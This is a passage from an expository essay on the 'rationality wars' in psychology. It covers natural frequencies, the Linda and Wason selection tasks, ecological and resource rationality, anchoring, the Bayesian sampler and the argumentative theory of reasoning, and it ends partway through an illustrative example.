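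McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams and simpler layouts helped with both formats. This suggests that people benefit from seeing which group contains which, and that counts are only one way to show it. The advantage of counts also depends on the question. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss asked about joint probabilities, such as the chance that someone is both ill and positive. The advantage didn't carry over in the same way, and it seemed to reverse when the information was in a two-by-two table.

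Asking for counts doesn't always prevent the conjunction fallacy either. Samuels and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of text would end in "-ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimate for "-ing" words was about three times as high, because they are easier to think of.

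This helps explain why experiments on the Linda problem seem to conflict. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, maintains that the fallacy largely disappears when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In the large online replication, each participant estimated only one of these numbers, and the fallacy remained. Counts seem to help when people consider both groups and can notice that one contains the other.

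Gigerenzer has also argued, more radically, that no answer about Linda can break the laws of probability. On the *frequentist* view, a probability is the proportion of cases in a defined group that have a certain feature, so the phrase "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning. Samuels and colleagues object that Gigerenzer cannot also claim that people's reasoning improves when they are given counts, because "if it ain't broken, you can't fix it." If the question about Linda were meaningless, like the question "Is Linda taller than?", the correct response would be "Huh?", and participants who gave a number would still be making an error. Besides, people talk about the chances of single events all the time.

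In 2024 Gigerenzer took the milder position that anyone may apply probabilities to single events, but psychologists shouldn't impose this on everyone else as a norm, especially when "probable" can also mean "plausible". This is a fair defence of some answers about Linda. It does little to defend the 95% answer to the medical test problem, because a doctor who thinks everyone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill will alarm about 50 healthy people for each sick one.

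Gigerenzer argues more convincingly that people reason better about probabilities when they learn them from experience. Before 1970, psychologists often let people learn from real random devices. Tversky himself, as a doctoral student, ran an experiment with 1,000 trials per participant. A 1967 review of 110 articles concluded that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. Tversky and Kahneman then switched to short written problems, which took minutes and offered no chance to learn. When Gigerenzer's group repeated the engineers-and-lawyers experiment and let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, base-rate neglect largely disappeared. Similarly, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich write in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* that people seem to follow Bayes' rule when they learn probabilities from experience, but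 not when they read about them.

### Heuristics and their surroundings

Gigerenzer's broader theory is *ecological rationality*, which judges a heuristic by how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it. He credits the idea to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors.

One of his examples is *take-the-best*, a heuristic for choosing between two options. Suppose you want to know which of two towns is larger. You check the most reliable clue first, perhaps whether each town has a university. If only one does, you choose that town and ignore the other clues. If both or neither do, you go on to the next clue.

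Ignoring information doesn't always make a decision worse. Suppose four clues for choosing between two options deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so adding up all the clues leads to the same choice as stopping at the first clue on which the options differ, a heuristic called take-the-best. Gigerenzer's colleagues proved that no method of weighing and adding can beat take-the-best when the weights follow this pattern. With little data, the heuristic can even do better, because a more complex method is more likely to fit chance patterns.

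Gigerenzer argues that logic and probability theory are the right norms only in *small worlds*, where a person knows every possible outcome of every action. Roulette is a small world, but launching a new product isn't, because it may have outcomes nobody has thought of. The statistician Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of modern expected utility theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside small worlds.

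This is a good reason not to call people irrational whenever they use a rule of thumb. But the four cards, the bank teller and the medical test are all small worlds, or close to it, and a heuristic that works elsewhere can still fail there. Stich describes a species of toad whose way of choosing food works well in the wild but badly in the laboratory. It learns from a single encounter to avoid a noxious millipede, yet it will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is full.

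Gigerenzer argues that such failures may not matter. With two colleagues, he searched more than a thousand articles on violations of the usual norms and found no evidence that the violations made people poorer, sicker or shorter-lived. But an experiment that lasts a few minutes is unlikely to detect such harm even if it exists.

### Answering a different question

People use context to work out what a speaker probably means, and they stop once they find a meaning that makes the remark worth saying. In 1995 Dan Sperber, who later co-created the argumentative theory, used this idea with Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto to explain people's answers to the selection task.

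When people read that a vowel always has an odd number on its other side, they most readily infer that there should be an odd number behind the E, so they turn it over. They may also infer that some cards have both a vowel and an odd number, which leads them to the E and the 5. Seeing that the claim rules out a vowel with an even number takes more effort, which people make only if that combination matters to them. Sperber and his colleagues therefore invented stories in which it did, such as one about a machine that had been printing faulty cards and had supposedly been repaired. In the most favourable versions, more than half of the participants chose the correct pair, even though the rule didn't require or forbid anyone to do anything. The account also explains why people do so well with rules about drinking age, where everyone is already thinking about rule-breakers.

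This convincingly explains the usual choice, but it doesn't make that choice correct. Stich recounts that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird took participants who had asked to see only the equivalent of the E and showed them the equivalent of a vowel behind the 4. Many agreed that this card proved the rule false, so they seem to have understood what would break it, yet they still insisted that they had needed to see only the E.

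In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Adler explained the Linda problem in terms of how people interpret conversation. Listeners expect what they are told to be relevant. If the question is just whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, her description has no bearing on the answer. Participants may therefore make the description relevant by taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". The usual answer is reasonable on that reading.

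García Campos (2024), in *El "Gran Debate sobre la Racionalidad"*, a Spanish-language review of the dispute, puts the share of people who read it that way at 20% to 50%. Even if this reading led half of all participants to rank the feminist bank teller higher, 39 percentage points of the original 89% would remain unexplained. The fallacy also appears when participants don't compare the two statements directly. Samuels and colleagues object more generally that experimenters who report good reasoning have rarely checked how their participants understood the question either. Some of those participants could have misunderstood it and given the right answer by accident.

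Framing effects may have a similar explanation. Gigerenzer cites experiments suggesting that a speaker's choice of words conveys information. Someone who calls a glass "half empty" has often just seen it full. A patient who hears a surgeon speak of survival rather than death may reasonably take this as encouragement. But some effects are hard to explain this way because the cue conveys no information about the answer. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

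### Choosing the most informative card

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that most people do well on the selection task when judged by a different norm. They argued that participants treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and want to find out whether the rule holds there. On this view, the best cards to turn over are those that should most reduce their uncertainty about the rule.

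Suppose you suspect that the oysters at a restaurant make people ill. You would ask people who ate the oysters whether they fell ill, and you might ask people who fell ill whether they had eaten the oysters. You probably wouldn't ask healthy people what they had for dinner, although one of them could refute the claim. Most people haven't eaten the oysters, so nearly every conversation would be wasted. This reasoning relies on the *rarity assumption*, which is that the things rules mention are usually uncommon.

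The theory measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

The sum is over the competing hypotheses *h*, and here there are two: that vowels always have odd numbers, and that letters and numbers are unrelated. If they are equally likely, H is 1 bit, and if you are certain which is true, H is 0. The value of a card is how much you can expect H to fall when you turn it over.

In a pack where 10% of cards have a vowel and 20% have an odd number, the E must have an odd number behind it if the rule is true, and has a 20% chance of one if the rule is false. Finding an odd number raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 83%, and finding an even number refutes it. On average, turning the E lowers H to 0.39, a gain of 0.61 bits of information. The table gives the results for all four cards, in this pack and in one where vowels and odd numbers are more common.

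| Card | 10% vowels, 20% odd numbers | 20% vowels, 50% odd numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 0.61 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 5 | 0.15 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 4 | 0.05 bits | 0.11 bits |
| C | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |

With rare features, the two best cards are the E and the 5, the pair people most often choose in the abstract task. But the second pack is closer to ordinary letters and numbers, and there the 4 is worth about three times as much as the 5. The theory therefore has to assume that people bring a habit from everyday life into a task where it doesn't fit. It also predicts that people will choose differently once they learn how common the features are. In 1999 Klaus Oberauer and colleagues tested this in three experiments and found that choices followed the frequencies only weakly, if at all.

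### Do abler people reveal the right answer?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West responded to all these defences with an argument from individual differences. They reasoned that if the usual answer were the wise one and the textbook answer a misunderstanding, the ablest people should tend to give the usual answer. But in the selection task, students with higher SAT scores more often give the textbook answer. The same is true of the Linda problem in its original form.

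This is evidence against the idea that the experimenters simply have the wrong norm, but it is far from proof. College admission tests reward people for setting aside what they know and taking a puzzle literally, so high scorers may just be better at guessing what the examiner wants. Ability is also a poor guide to which norms are correct. In many experiments it has almost no relation to base-rate neglect, but that doesn't make the base rate irrelevant to the medical test.

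The argument is stronger against a narrower claim. Oaksford and Chater may be right that the usual choice of cards is a good habit in everyday life. But the task is about four particular cards, and more able people seem to find it easier to drop the habit when a question requires a different approach. On that view, people who choose the E and the 5 are making an understandable mistake.

### Ending the rationality wars

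Samuels, Stich and Bishop tried to reconcile the followers of Tversky and Kahneman with evolutionary psychologists, a group in which they include Gigerenzer, by separating each side's central claims from its rhetoric. The first camp claims that people get many probability problems wrong, often because they rely on heuristics. The second claims that people get many such problems right, often because natural selection equipped them to do so. Both claims can be true. The conflict comes from exaggerations, such as the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's remark that our minds are "not built" to work by the rules of probability, or Gigerenzer's that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality".

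They then looked for a disagreement that would remain after more careful wording. One might judge people's answers or the mental mechanisms behind them. The standard might be the formal rules, accuracy in today's world, accuracy on the problems a mechanism evolved to solve, or whether a mechanism is the best possible within its limits. They found no real dispute about how rational people are under any combination of target and standard that made sense.

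Gigerenzer replied in 2024 that they "missed the very point". He argued that they treated the quarrel as one about whether the glass of rationality is half full or half empty, when the two sides disagree about what should be in the glass. The quarrel was bitter, and he quotes a biography according to which Tversky wanted to destroy him.

Each side is right about a different question. García Campos similarly argues that the "Great Rationality Debate" is several debates, some about how people reason and others about how they should. On the medical test, both camps accept the same answer and agree that most people miss it. They disagree about whether the formal norms also apply to an uncertain world where nobody can list the possibilities, and evidence from puzzles with known answers cannot settle that. Samuels and colleagues partly acknowledged this kind of dispute when they listed the meaning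 of probability, and whether each problem has only one correct answer, among the remaining disagreements.

The two sides also draw different practical lessons. The economist Richard Thaler, who favours "nudging" people towards better choices, has said that our ability to cure people's biases is quite limited. Gigerenzer prefers to teach people. He reports that about 80% of 1,000 gynaecologists on his courses could not at first interpret a positive mammogram, and that almost all of them could after an hour's training with natural frequencies. That is an impressive result for so short a lesson, but they were tested straight afterwards, so we don't know how many would still remember the method a year later.

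## Could the mistakes be the best a limited mind can do?

A chess player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations to be sure of the best move. Herbert Simon used this example to argue that a theory of rationality must allow for the limits of the mind, an approach he called *bounded rationality*. Since people cannot examine everything, Simon proposed that they *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who hopes to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles may take the second, because all its payoffs are above $5, and never look at the other five.

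Simon's proposal left open how good is good enough, and how long a person should keep searching. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, traces later attempts to answer these questions. The statistician I. J. Good suggested subtracting a penalty for deliberation from expected utility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues then developed a mathematical theory in which a program is rational if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same time.

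### The price of thinking

Psychologists who apply this theory to people call it *resource rationality*. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental procedure for a task, *h\**, as

h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] )

H is the set of procedures a person's brain can run, and "argmax" picks the one that makes the quantity in brackets largest. The term u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision the procedure produces, and E is an average weighted by probability. The cost term depends on the time *t* the procedure takes, the mental resources ρ it uses (such as working memory), and λ, the value those resources would have had in other uses.

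Suppose you can win a prize by choosing the better of two options, and you decide by imagining how each might turn out. Each imagined outcome, or *sample*, favours the better option with probability 0.7. With one sample, you choose correctly 70% of the time. With three, you follow the majority, so you choose correctly if all three favour the better option (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. The table shows the expected prize after deducting 5% of the prize for each sample, and then after deducting 1.25% instead.

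| Samples | Correct choices | Net payoff at 5% each | Net payoff at 1.25% each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 63.4% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 58.7% | 77.4% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 52.4% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 45.1% | 78.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 37.2% | 78.4% |

If the effort of imagining one outcome is worth 5% of the prize, it is best to imagine just one and act on it, even though you will be wrong 30% of the time. If the prize becomes four times as large and the effort stays the same, that effort is worth only 1.25% of the prize, and it is best to imagine nine outcomes before acting.

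This may explain a habit called *probability matching*. People who have learned that one of two buttons pays out on 70% of trials tend to press it on about 70% of trials, although they would earn more by pressing it every time. Someone who imagined a single outcome, or sample, before each press would do the same. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues that a single sample is best whenever carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. Larger rewards should lead people to take more samples, and in experiments people do press the better button more often as the payments rise.

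Working out the best number of samples takes time and effort, so people would gain little if they had to do it before every decision. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't do it, because evolution and learning have already given them good procedures for most situations. Gigerenzer still objects that advocates of logical rationality took over Simon's term "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation under constraints, when Simon wanted a theory for situations in which nobody can optimise. The formula above does assume known outcomes and probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths have a looser version that requires only the best procedure given what experience and evolution have revealed about the environment, but so far researchers have applied the approach only to laboratory tasks with a simple, known structure.

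### Why estimates stay near their starting point

Anchoring seems hard to reconcile with any theory that people reason well. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number, the anchor, and adjust it too little. Sometimes people supply a sensible anchor themselves. For example, Americans who estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust down because the air is thinner.

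In Lieder's model, the mind adjusts an estimate by considering one small change after another. It is more likely to accept a change if the new value is more plausible than the current one, so the estimate gradually moves towards the values that best fit what the person knows, though some steps go in the wrong direction. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones. As a simplified example, suppose that an estimate starts 20 units from the right answer and that each step removes a fifth of the remaining error on average. The first three steps remove 4, 3.2 and about 2.6 units. If a step is worth taking only when it removes more than 3 units of error, the best policy is to stop after two steps, still 12.8 units out. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) had found that decisions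 can be reasonably accurate long before the influence of the starting value has worn off.

The model implies that people should adjust further from an anchor when the penalty for errors is higher, and less far when the penalty for taking time is higher. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people online to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants saw the timetable and ten earlier departures. Depending on the round, they lost points for every second they took, for inaccuracy, for both or for neither. The first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, let people start from their own guess. The second, with 43, supplied an anchor by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. The table shows how far, on average, people moved from the anchor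 towards the actual departure time.

| What cost points | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

With both sorts of anchor, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly. The model predicts this, but the prediction is not very demanding, since most theories would also predict that people hurry when they pay for every second. A stricter test would check whether adjustment changes gradually as the costs change. The experiments used only two levels of each cost, so people may have been switching between a fast and a slow way of estimating, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

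The model also does not easily explain why people covered only 58% of the distance, or 44% from a supplied anchor, when errors were penalized and time was not. Perhaps participants still wanted to avoid the effort of thinking, or to finish and move on to other paid work. But part of the shortfall probably comes from the measure. The buses left at partly random times, so even the best possible predictions would have varied less than the departures did, and the analysis would have counted the difference as anchoring. The differences between conditions are therefore better evidence than the percentages.

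The model explains why people stop adjusting early, but not why they start from a useless number. Lieder suggests that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for mentioning 65, so it is sensible to treat the number as a hint. That can't justify starting from a number from a wheel of fortune, unless the habit is so useful elsewhere that it isn't worth suppressing.

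### The Bayesian sampler

Sampling may also explain why people's probability judgements contradict one another. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, give the example of a coconut shy, a fairground stall where players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. To judge your chances, you might remember or imagine some throws and count the successes. If you imagine one throw and it succeeds, the count implies that you can't miss. The estimate improves very slowly as the sample grows. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain of getting within two percentage points of the right figure.

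It is wiser to hedge. In the Bayesian sampler, people combine the count with a prior belief about what probabilities are like:

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of samples and S is the number in which the event happens. The prior has the same effect as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If P is the probability that a very large number of samples would give, a person's average estimate is

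average estimate = N / (N + 2β) × P + β / (N + 2β)

With eight samples and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.8P + 0.1, which is 14% for an event with a probability of 5% and 86% for one with a probability of 95%. People's judgements also tend to avoid the extremes.

Pulling every estimate towards one half makes the estimates inconsistent. Suppose your one imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off. You would put the chance of a hit at 2/3, the chance of a hit that knocks the coconut off at 2/3, and the chance of a hit that leaves it in place at 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, 2/3, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues think this inconsistency is worth accepting, because estimates from small samples would rarely be consistent anyway, and pulling each one towards one half usually brings it closer to the truth.

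The conjunction fallacy follows if people draw fewer samples for "A and B", which takes longer to check than A alone. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. With eight samples for the bank teller, the average estimate is 14%. With three for the feminist bank teller, it is 0.6 × 4% + 20%, or about 22%. However, the fallacy is often more common when people choose between the two statements than when they estimate each probability. Someone comparing the statements could easily use the same samples for both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and may draw more samples when they have to estimate a probability.

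A theory that credits people with less rationality makes nearly the same predictions. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people count remembered events but misread each one with probability *d*, taking some failures for successes and vice versa. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)P + d. With d = 0.1 this is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as in the example above. Sensible hedging and faulty memory could therefore produce the same average judgements.

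The theories differ over conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine frosty days and count the icy ones. In Costello and Watts's model, they go through days in general and may misread both the frost and the ice. Zhu and colleagues tested the difference with equations that link conditional and simple probabilities. For instance, the chance of frost times the chance that a frosty day is icy must equal the chance of ice times the chance that an icy day is frosty. For four other equations they examined, Costello and Watts's model predicts no error on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts errors when two events tend to occur together, in one direction if the events are rare and in the opposite direction if they are common.

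Fifty-nine students judged the chances of "icy" and "frosty" weather in England, which are rare and go together, and of "normal" and "typical" weather, which are common and go together. Seven of the eight results showed a reliable error in the direction the sampler predicted. In an experiment with 84 students and more loosely related pairs, such as "windy" and "cloudy", the equations held on average. The noise model predicts this, but the result also fits the sampler, which predicted errors too small to detect. The sampler best fit the average judgements of 68% of participants in one experiment and 62% in the other. The comparison was less clear for the spread of individual answers, and the noise model did better in the second experiment if people could be drawing 24 or more samples.

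The icy-weather result is good evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities, but weaker evidence that they are rational. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a noise model in which people also imagined frosty days directly would match the sampler's average predictions. They add that the sampler doesn't use the best possible prior. Another prior is about as easy to apply and would keep the average judgements consistent, but people's judgements don't fit it. They guess that real events are often too ambiguous for people to tell which version of that prior to use. If that is wrong, people are hedging sensibly but could do better with about the same effort.

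### Can the theory be wrong?

In the prize example, one sample is the best choice whenever a sample costs between about 4.2% and 20% of the prize. A psychologist who saw people take one sample could call them rational by assuming a cost in that range, and could do the same for people who took nine by assuming a lower cost. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the approach doesn't restrict which limits a model can include. Researchers assume that time is scarce when they model decisions and that storage is scarce when they model memory. Bates, Sims and Jacobs warn that this invites "just-so" theorizing, and they would prefer a single constraint for every domain, on how much information the mind can carry.

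Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless assumptions about costs could make "genuinely irrational behaviors" look rational. They propose measuring the mind's limits separately, for instance by testing working memory or timing simple mental operations, and then predicting behaviour that wasn't used to build the model. Experimenters can also change the costs, as in the bus experiments. Costs that explain why someone takes one sample for a small prize will not explain why they still take one when the prize is four times as large.

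In practice such measurements are rare. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur in British English, but when they fitted the model to participants they let β take any value from 0 to 1 and N any value from 1 to 250. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to choices, confidence and response times. This should leave less freedom in fitting the model, because the same samples have to account for both people's answers and how long they take to give them.

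The approach has had one success that would be hard to get by changing its assumptions about the time and effort of thinking after seeing the results. A computer program searched for the best strategy for choosing among several gambles when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. It found a rule that psychologists had not described, which is to look only at what each gamble pays for the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this rule in the situations where it is best. In other comparisons, people fell short. In planning tasks they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and they agreed with the best strategy on only about 55% of their steps. When judging which way dots are moving on a screen, people gather too much evidence before they answer.

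The 2025 dispute over prospect theory also bears on whether the effort of thinking explains people's errors about risk. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model in which limited attention produces the theory's distorted probabilities. If the effort of calculation causes these distortions, they should also appear in Oprea's "mirrors", tasks that keep the arithmetic but remove the risk. The reanalysis by Banki and colleagues, which Oprea disputes, counts against this explanation for people who understand the task. Researchers can hardly settle whether effort explains the errors until they agree on what the errors are, and the methods that Bernheim and colleagues compared in 2026 identified different errors.

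These tests can refute particular models, but it is less clear what would refute the general principle. Lieder and Griffiths describe it as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They nevertheless propose that "cognitive bias" should mean a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic or probability theory. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Pothos and Pleskac (2022) leave open whether limits on computation should change what counts as rational, and note that in medicine and law people want the best possible decision, not just an adequate one. A doctor who misreads a test may have used limited time well, but the patient still has the wrong diagnosis. It seems better to judge separately whether an answer is right and whether the person could reasonably have done better.

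### One-sided thinking with time to spare

Saving effort is a poor explanation for errors that take effort. Lieder and Griffiths observe that people often hold shallow or mistaken beliefs about subjects like astronomy and philosophy, and argue that this can be resource-rational because such beliefs rarely affect important decisions. This would explain why someone has a vague opinion and spends little time on it, but not why people who do spend time on a question so often look for reasons on their own side, a tendency known as myside bias.

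Suppose someone spends an evening reading about a proposed bypass and collects nine arguments against it and none in favour. A tenth argument against will probably tell them less than a first argument in favour, and the two take about as much work to find. By the formula, a reader who wants an accurate view should have started looking for arguments in favour long before this point. Lieder and Griffiths cite work suggesting that looking for confirming cases can be an efficient way to test a hypothesis. That may help explain how people approach the 2-4-6 task, where they have no stake in the rule, but it gives no reason to search harder for objections to other people's views than to one's own.

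A defender of resource rationality could count other benefits as utility, such as winning the argument or keeping the respect of neighbours who oppose the bypass. A one-sided search might then be worth the effort. But this would explain the search mostly by what people gain from reasoning rather than by the limits of their minds.

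## What does the argumentative theory of reasoning say?

Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's *argumentative theory* holds that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others give them. The theory is built around the difference between forming an opinion and arguing for one. For example, nine arguments against a bypass and none in favour are a poor basis for deciding whether to support it, but they are useful for opposing it at a public meeting.

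The more traditional view is that reasoning evolved to help individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning also introduces new mistakes, and that people who reason about an intuitive belief tend to defend it rather than correct it. Some psychologists have suggested that reasoning evolved to help people deal with new situations and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber reply that this describes learning in general rather than anything specific to reasoning.

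### Intuitions about reasons

To explain how reasoning works, Mercier and Sperber propose that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms for inference. One might judge how far away an object is, and another what somebody is feeling. These mechanisms work unconsciously, so people notice the conclusions but not how they reached them.

Some of the mechanisms deal with beliefs, sentences and other *representations* instead of ordinary objects. To guess that a colleague thinks the meeting starts at three, you have to represent the colleague's belief, whether or not it is true. Mercier and Sperber propose that one such mechanism deals with reasons. It produces an intuition about how strongly a premise supports a conclusion.

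Suppose a week's newspapers are lying on a neighbour's doorstep. You can see at once that this is a good reason to think the neighbour is away, and that the colour of the front door is not. If someone asked why, you could say that people at home usually pick up their newspapers, but you would then be relying on another intuition, that this fact connects the newspapers with the neighbour's absence. If every step needed a further argument, no argument could end. Mercier and Sperber give the example of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which most people find convincing although philosophers still disagree about what makes it a good argument.

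People use these intuitions consciously when they link several steps into a longer argument, state it to others, or decide whether to accept its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber call this conscious use reasoning. Their account therefore differs from theories that treat deliberation as a system separate from intuition. The mechanism deals only with reasons, but it is useful everywhere because people can have reasons for beliefs about anything.

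Logic plays a smaller part in the argumentative theory than in most theories of reasoning. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, describe it as a rhetorical tool that makes arguments clearer but often exaggerates how strongly the premises support the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that if newspapers pile up outside a house, nobody is home, and since newspapers have piled up outside the neighbour's house, the neighbour must be away. The argument is valid, but it makes the conclusion sound too certain, because the neighbour might be ill in bed.

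### Why listeners need arguments

A trait can have several uses, so Mercier and Sperber look for the one it suits best. Humans can run and walk, but feet that rest on the whole sole are better suited to walking, which is evidence that walking is their main function. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes helps a person thinking alone, but they claim its features are better suited to argument.

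Their evolutionary argument begins with communication, which can last only if both speakers and listeners gain from it. If listeners lost out too often, they would stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to speak. Some animal signals are hard to fake. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the bird is strong enough to carry it. But most human statements take almost no effort to make and come with no proof that they are true, and speakers can often gain by misleading people.

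Listeners therefore need ways to guard against false or dishonest information. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) call these defences "epistemic vigilance" in their paper of that name, and compare them to how people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, usually without noticing it. Vigilance in this sense allows a great deal of trust, but not blind trust.

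One form of vigilance concerns the speaker. Three-year-olds already consider an informant's competence to some extent, and between the ages of three and six children gradually learn to distrust people who mean harm. Another concerns what the speaker says. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells you that Gil is 22. Medical training takes years, so you must either doubt your friend or change your mind about Gil. Sperber and colleagues argue that checking a remark against your beliefs takes little extra effort, because you have to bring related beliefs to mind anyway to understand it.

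Some psychologists think that people are much less vigilant than this. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about supposed words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and were then shown whether each was true or false. When they were distracted while being shown this, they tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed each one automatically. Sperber and colleagues reply that learning that a Monishna is not a star told the participants nothing of interest to them. When another group of researchers used statements such as "Patrick is a good father", which are informative even when false, the effect disappeared. So people seem to check what they hear, at least when it matters to them.

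A vigilant listener who rejects every surprising claim will miss some that are true. Mercier (2011), in *The Argumentative Theory*, imagines two of our ancestors who can talk but cannot reason. When they disagree, neither can change the other's mind unless the listener trusts the speaker more than their own opinion.

An argument lets the speaker get round this obstacle. The speaker looks for premises that the listener already believes, or will accept on trust, and shows that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she just says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits too, and can judge for himself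 what they suggest without having to trust Barbara's opinion.

Many people took the theory to mean that reasoning evolved to manipulate others. Sperber (2017, *The Function of Reason*) thinks the theory owed much of its early success to this misunderstanding. If arguments only helped speakers to manipulate listeners, natural selection would have favoured listeners who ignored them. For the theory to work, therefore, people must be good at recognising strong arguments as well as eager to argue for their own side.

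### What the theory predicts

Mercier rejects the common objection that evolutionary explanations of the mind are untestable stories. He argues that a claim about function can be wrong in the same way as a claim about a tool. Someone who thinks a hammer is for driving screws can try it and find out otherwise. The table lists the argumentative theory's main predictions and what would count against each, drawing on the 2011 article and on Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*.

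| Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| People argue well when they have someone to convince or a real argument to assess | People argue as badly in debates as they do on logic puzzles |
| People mostly produce reasons for their own side | People can easily set this bias aside, or it is just as common in mental processes that don't involve reasons |
| People assess other people's reasons more fairly and strictly than their own | People are deeply biased against good reasons that challenge their views |
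| Groups do better when their members disagree but want the same result | Discussion fails more often than it helps |
| People without a clear intuition choose the option that is easiest to justify | The pull of that option gets no stronger when people have to justify themselves |

Some of these predictions test the theory better than others. Mercier and Sperber admit that other theories make most of the same predictions, and claim only that theirs better explains why the results occur. Most of the evidence also predates the theory. Mercier said in 2011 that their work had so far mainly reviewed published experiments. Fitting results that were already known gives a theory some support, but less than predicting them in advance.

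The prediction about myside bias is also less clear than it looks. In the 2011 article, Mercier and Sperber write that the genuine bias should occur only in argumentative situations, but on the next page they write that finding it only in argumentative settings would be evidence against their theory. They can reconcile these statements by saying that people who reason alone are often preparing for a possible later argument. But people might one day have to defend almost any opinion, so it is hard to think of a case of bias in solitary reasoning that this explanation would exclude.

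People seem able to find objections to claims, but rarely look for them when the claim is theirs. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which every participant quickly found counterarguments to a claim that was not their own. In another, nearly all of a group of mock jurors could argue against a verdict other than the one they had reached. Limited memory therefore seems unlikely to be why people overlook objections to their own claims, since it should make objections to any claim hard to find.

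Asher Koriat and colleagues found something similar in 1980, when they asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants who then had to list reasons why their answer might be wrong were less overconfident. Those who listed reasons in favour of their answer were as overconfident as those who listed none, probably because people were already thinking of reasons in favour without being told to.

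### How a one-sided search can help

Suppose Ana and Ben's electricity bill has doubled. Ana blames the old freezer in the garage, and Ben blames the tumble dryer. Ana says old freezers waste power. Ben replies that the freezer was nearly as old last year, when the bills were low, so Ana checks it and finds that the door seal has split and the motor never stops. Ben checks the bills and finds that they began to rise in March, the month they bought the dryer. Ana points out that the July bill was just as high, even though they dried everything outdoors that month. Ben stops blaming the dryer, and they replace the freezer's seal.

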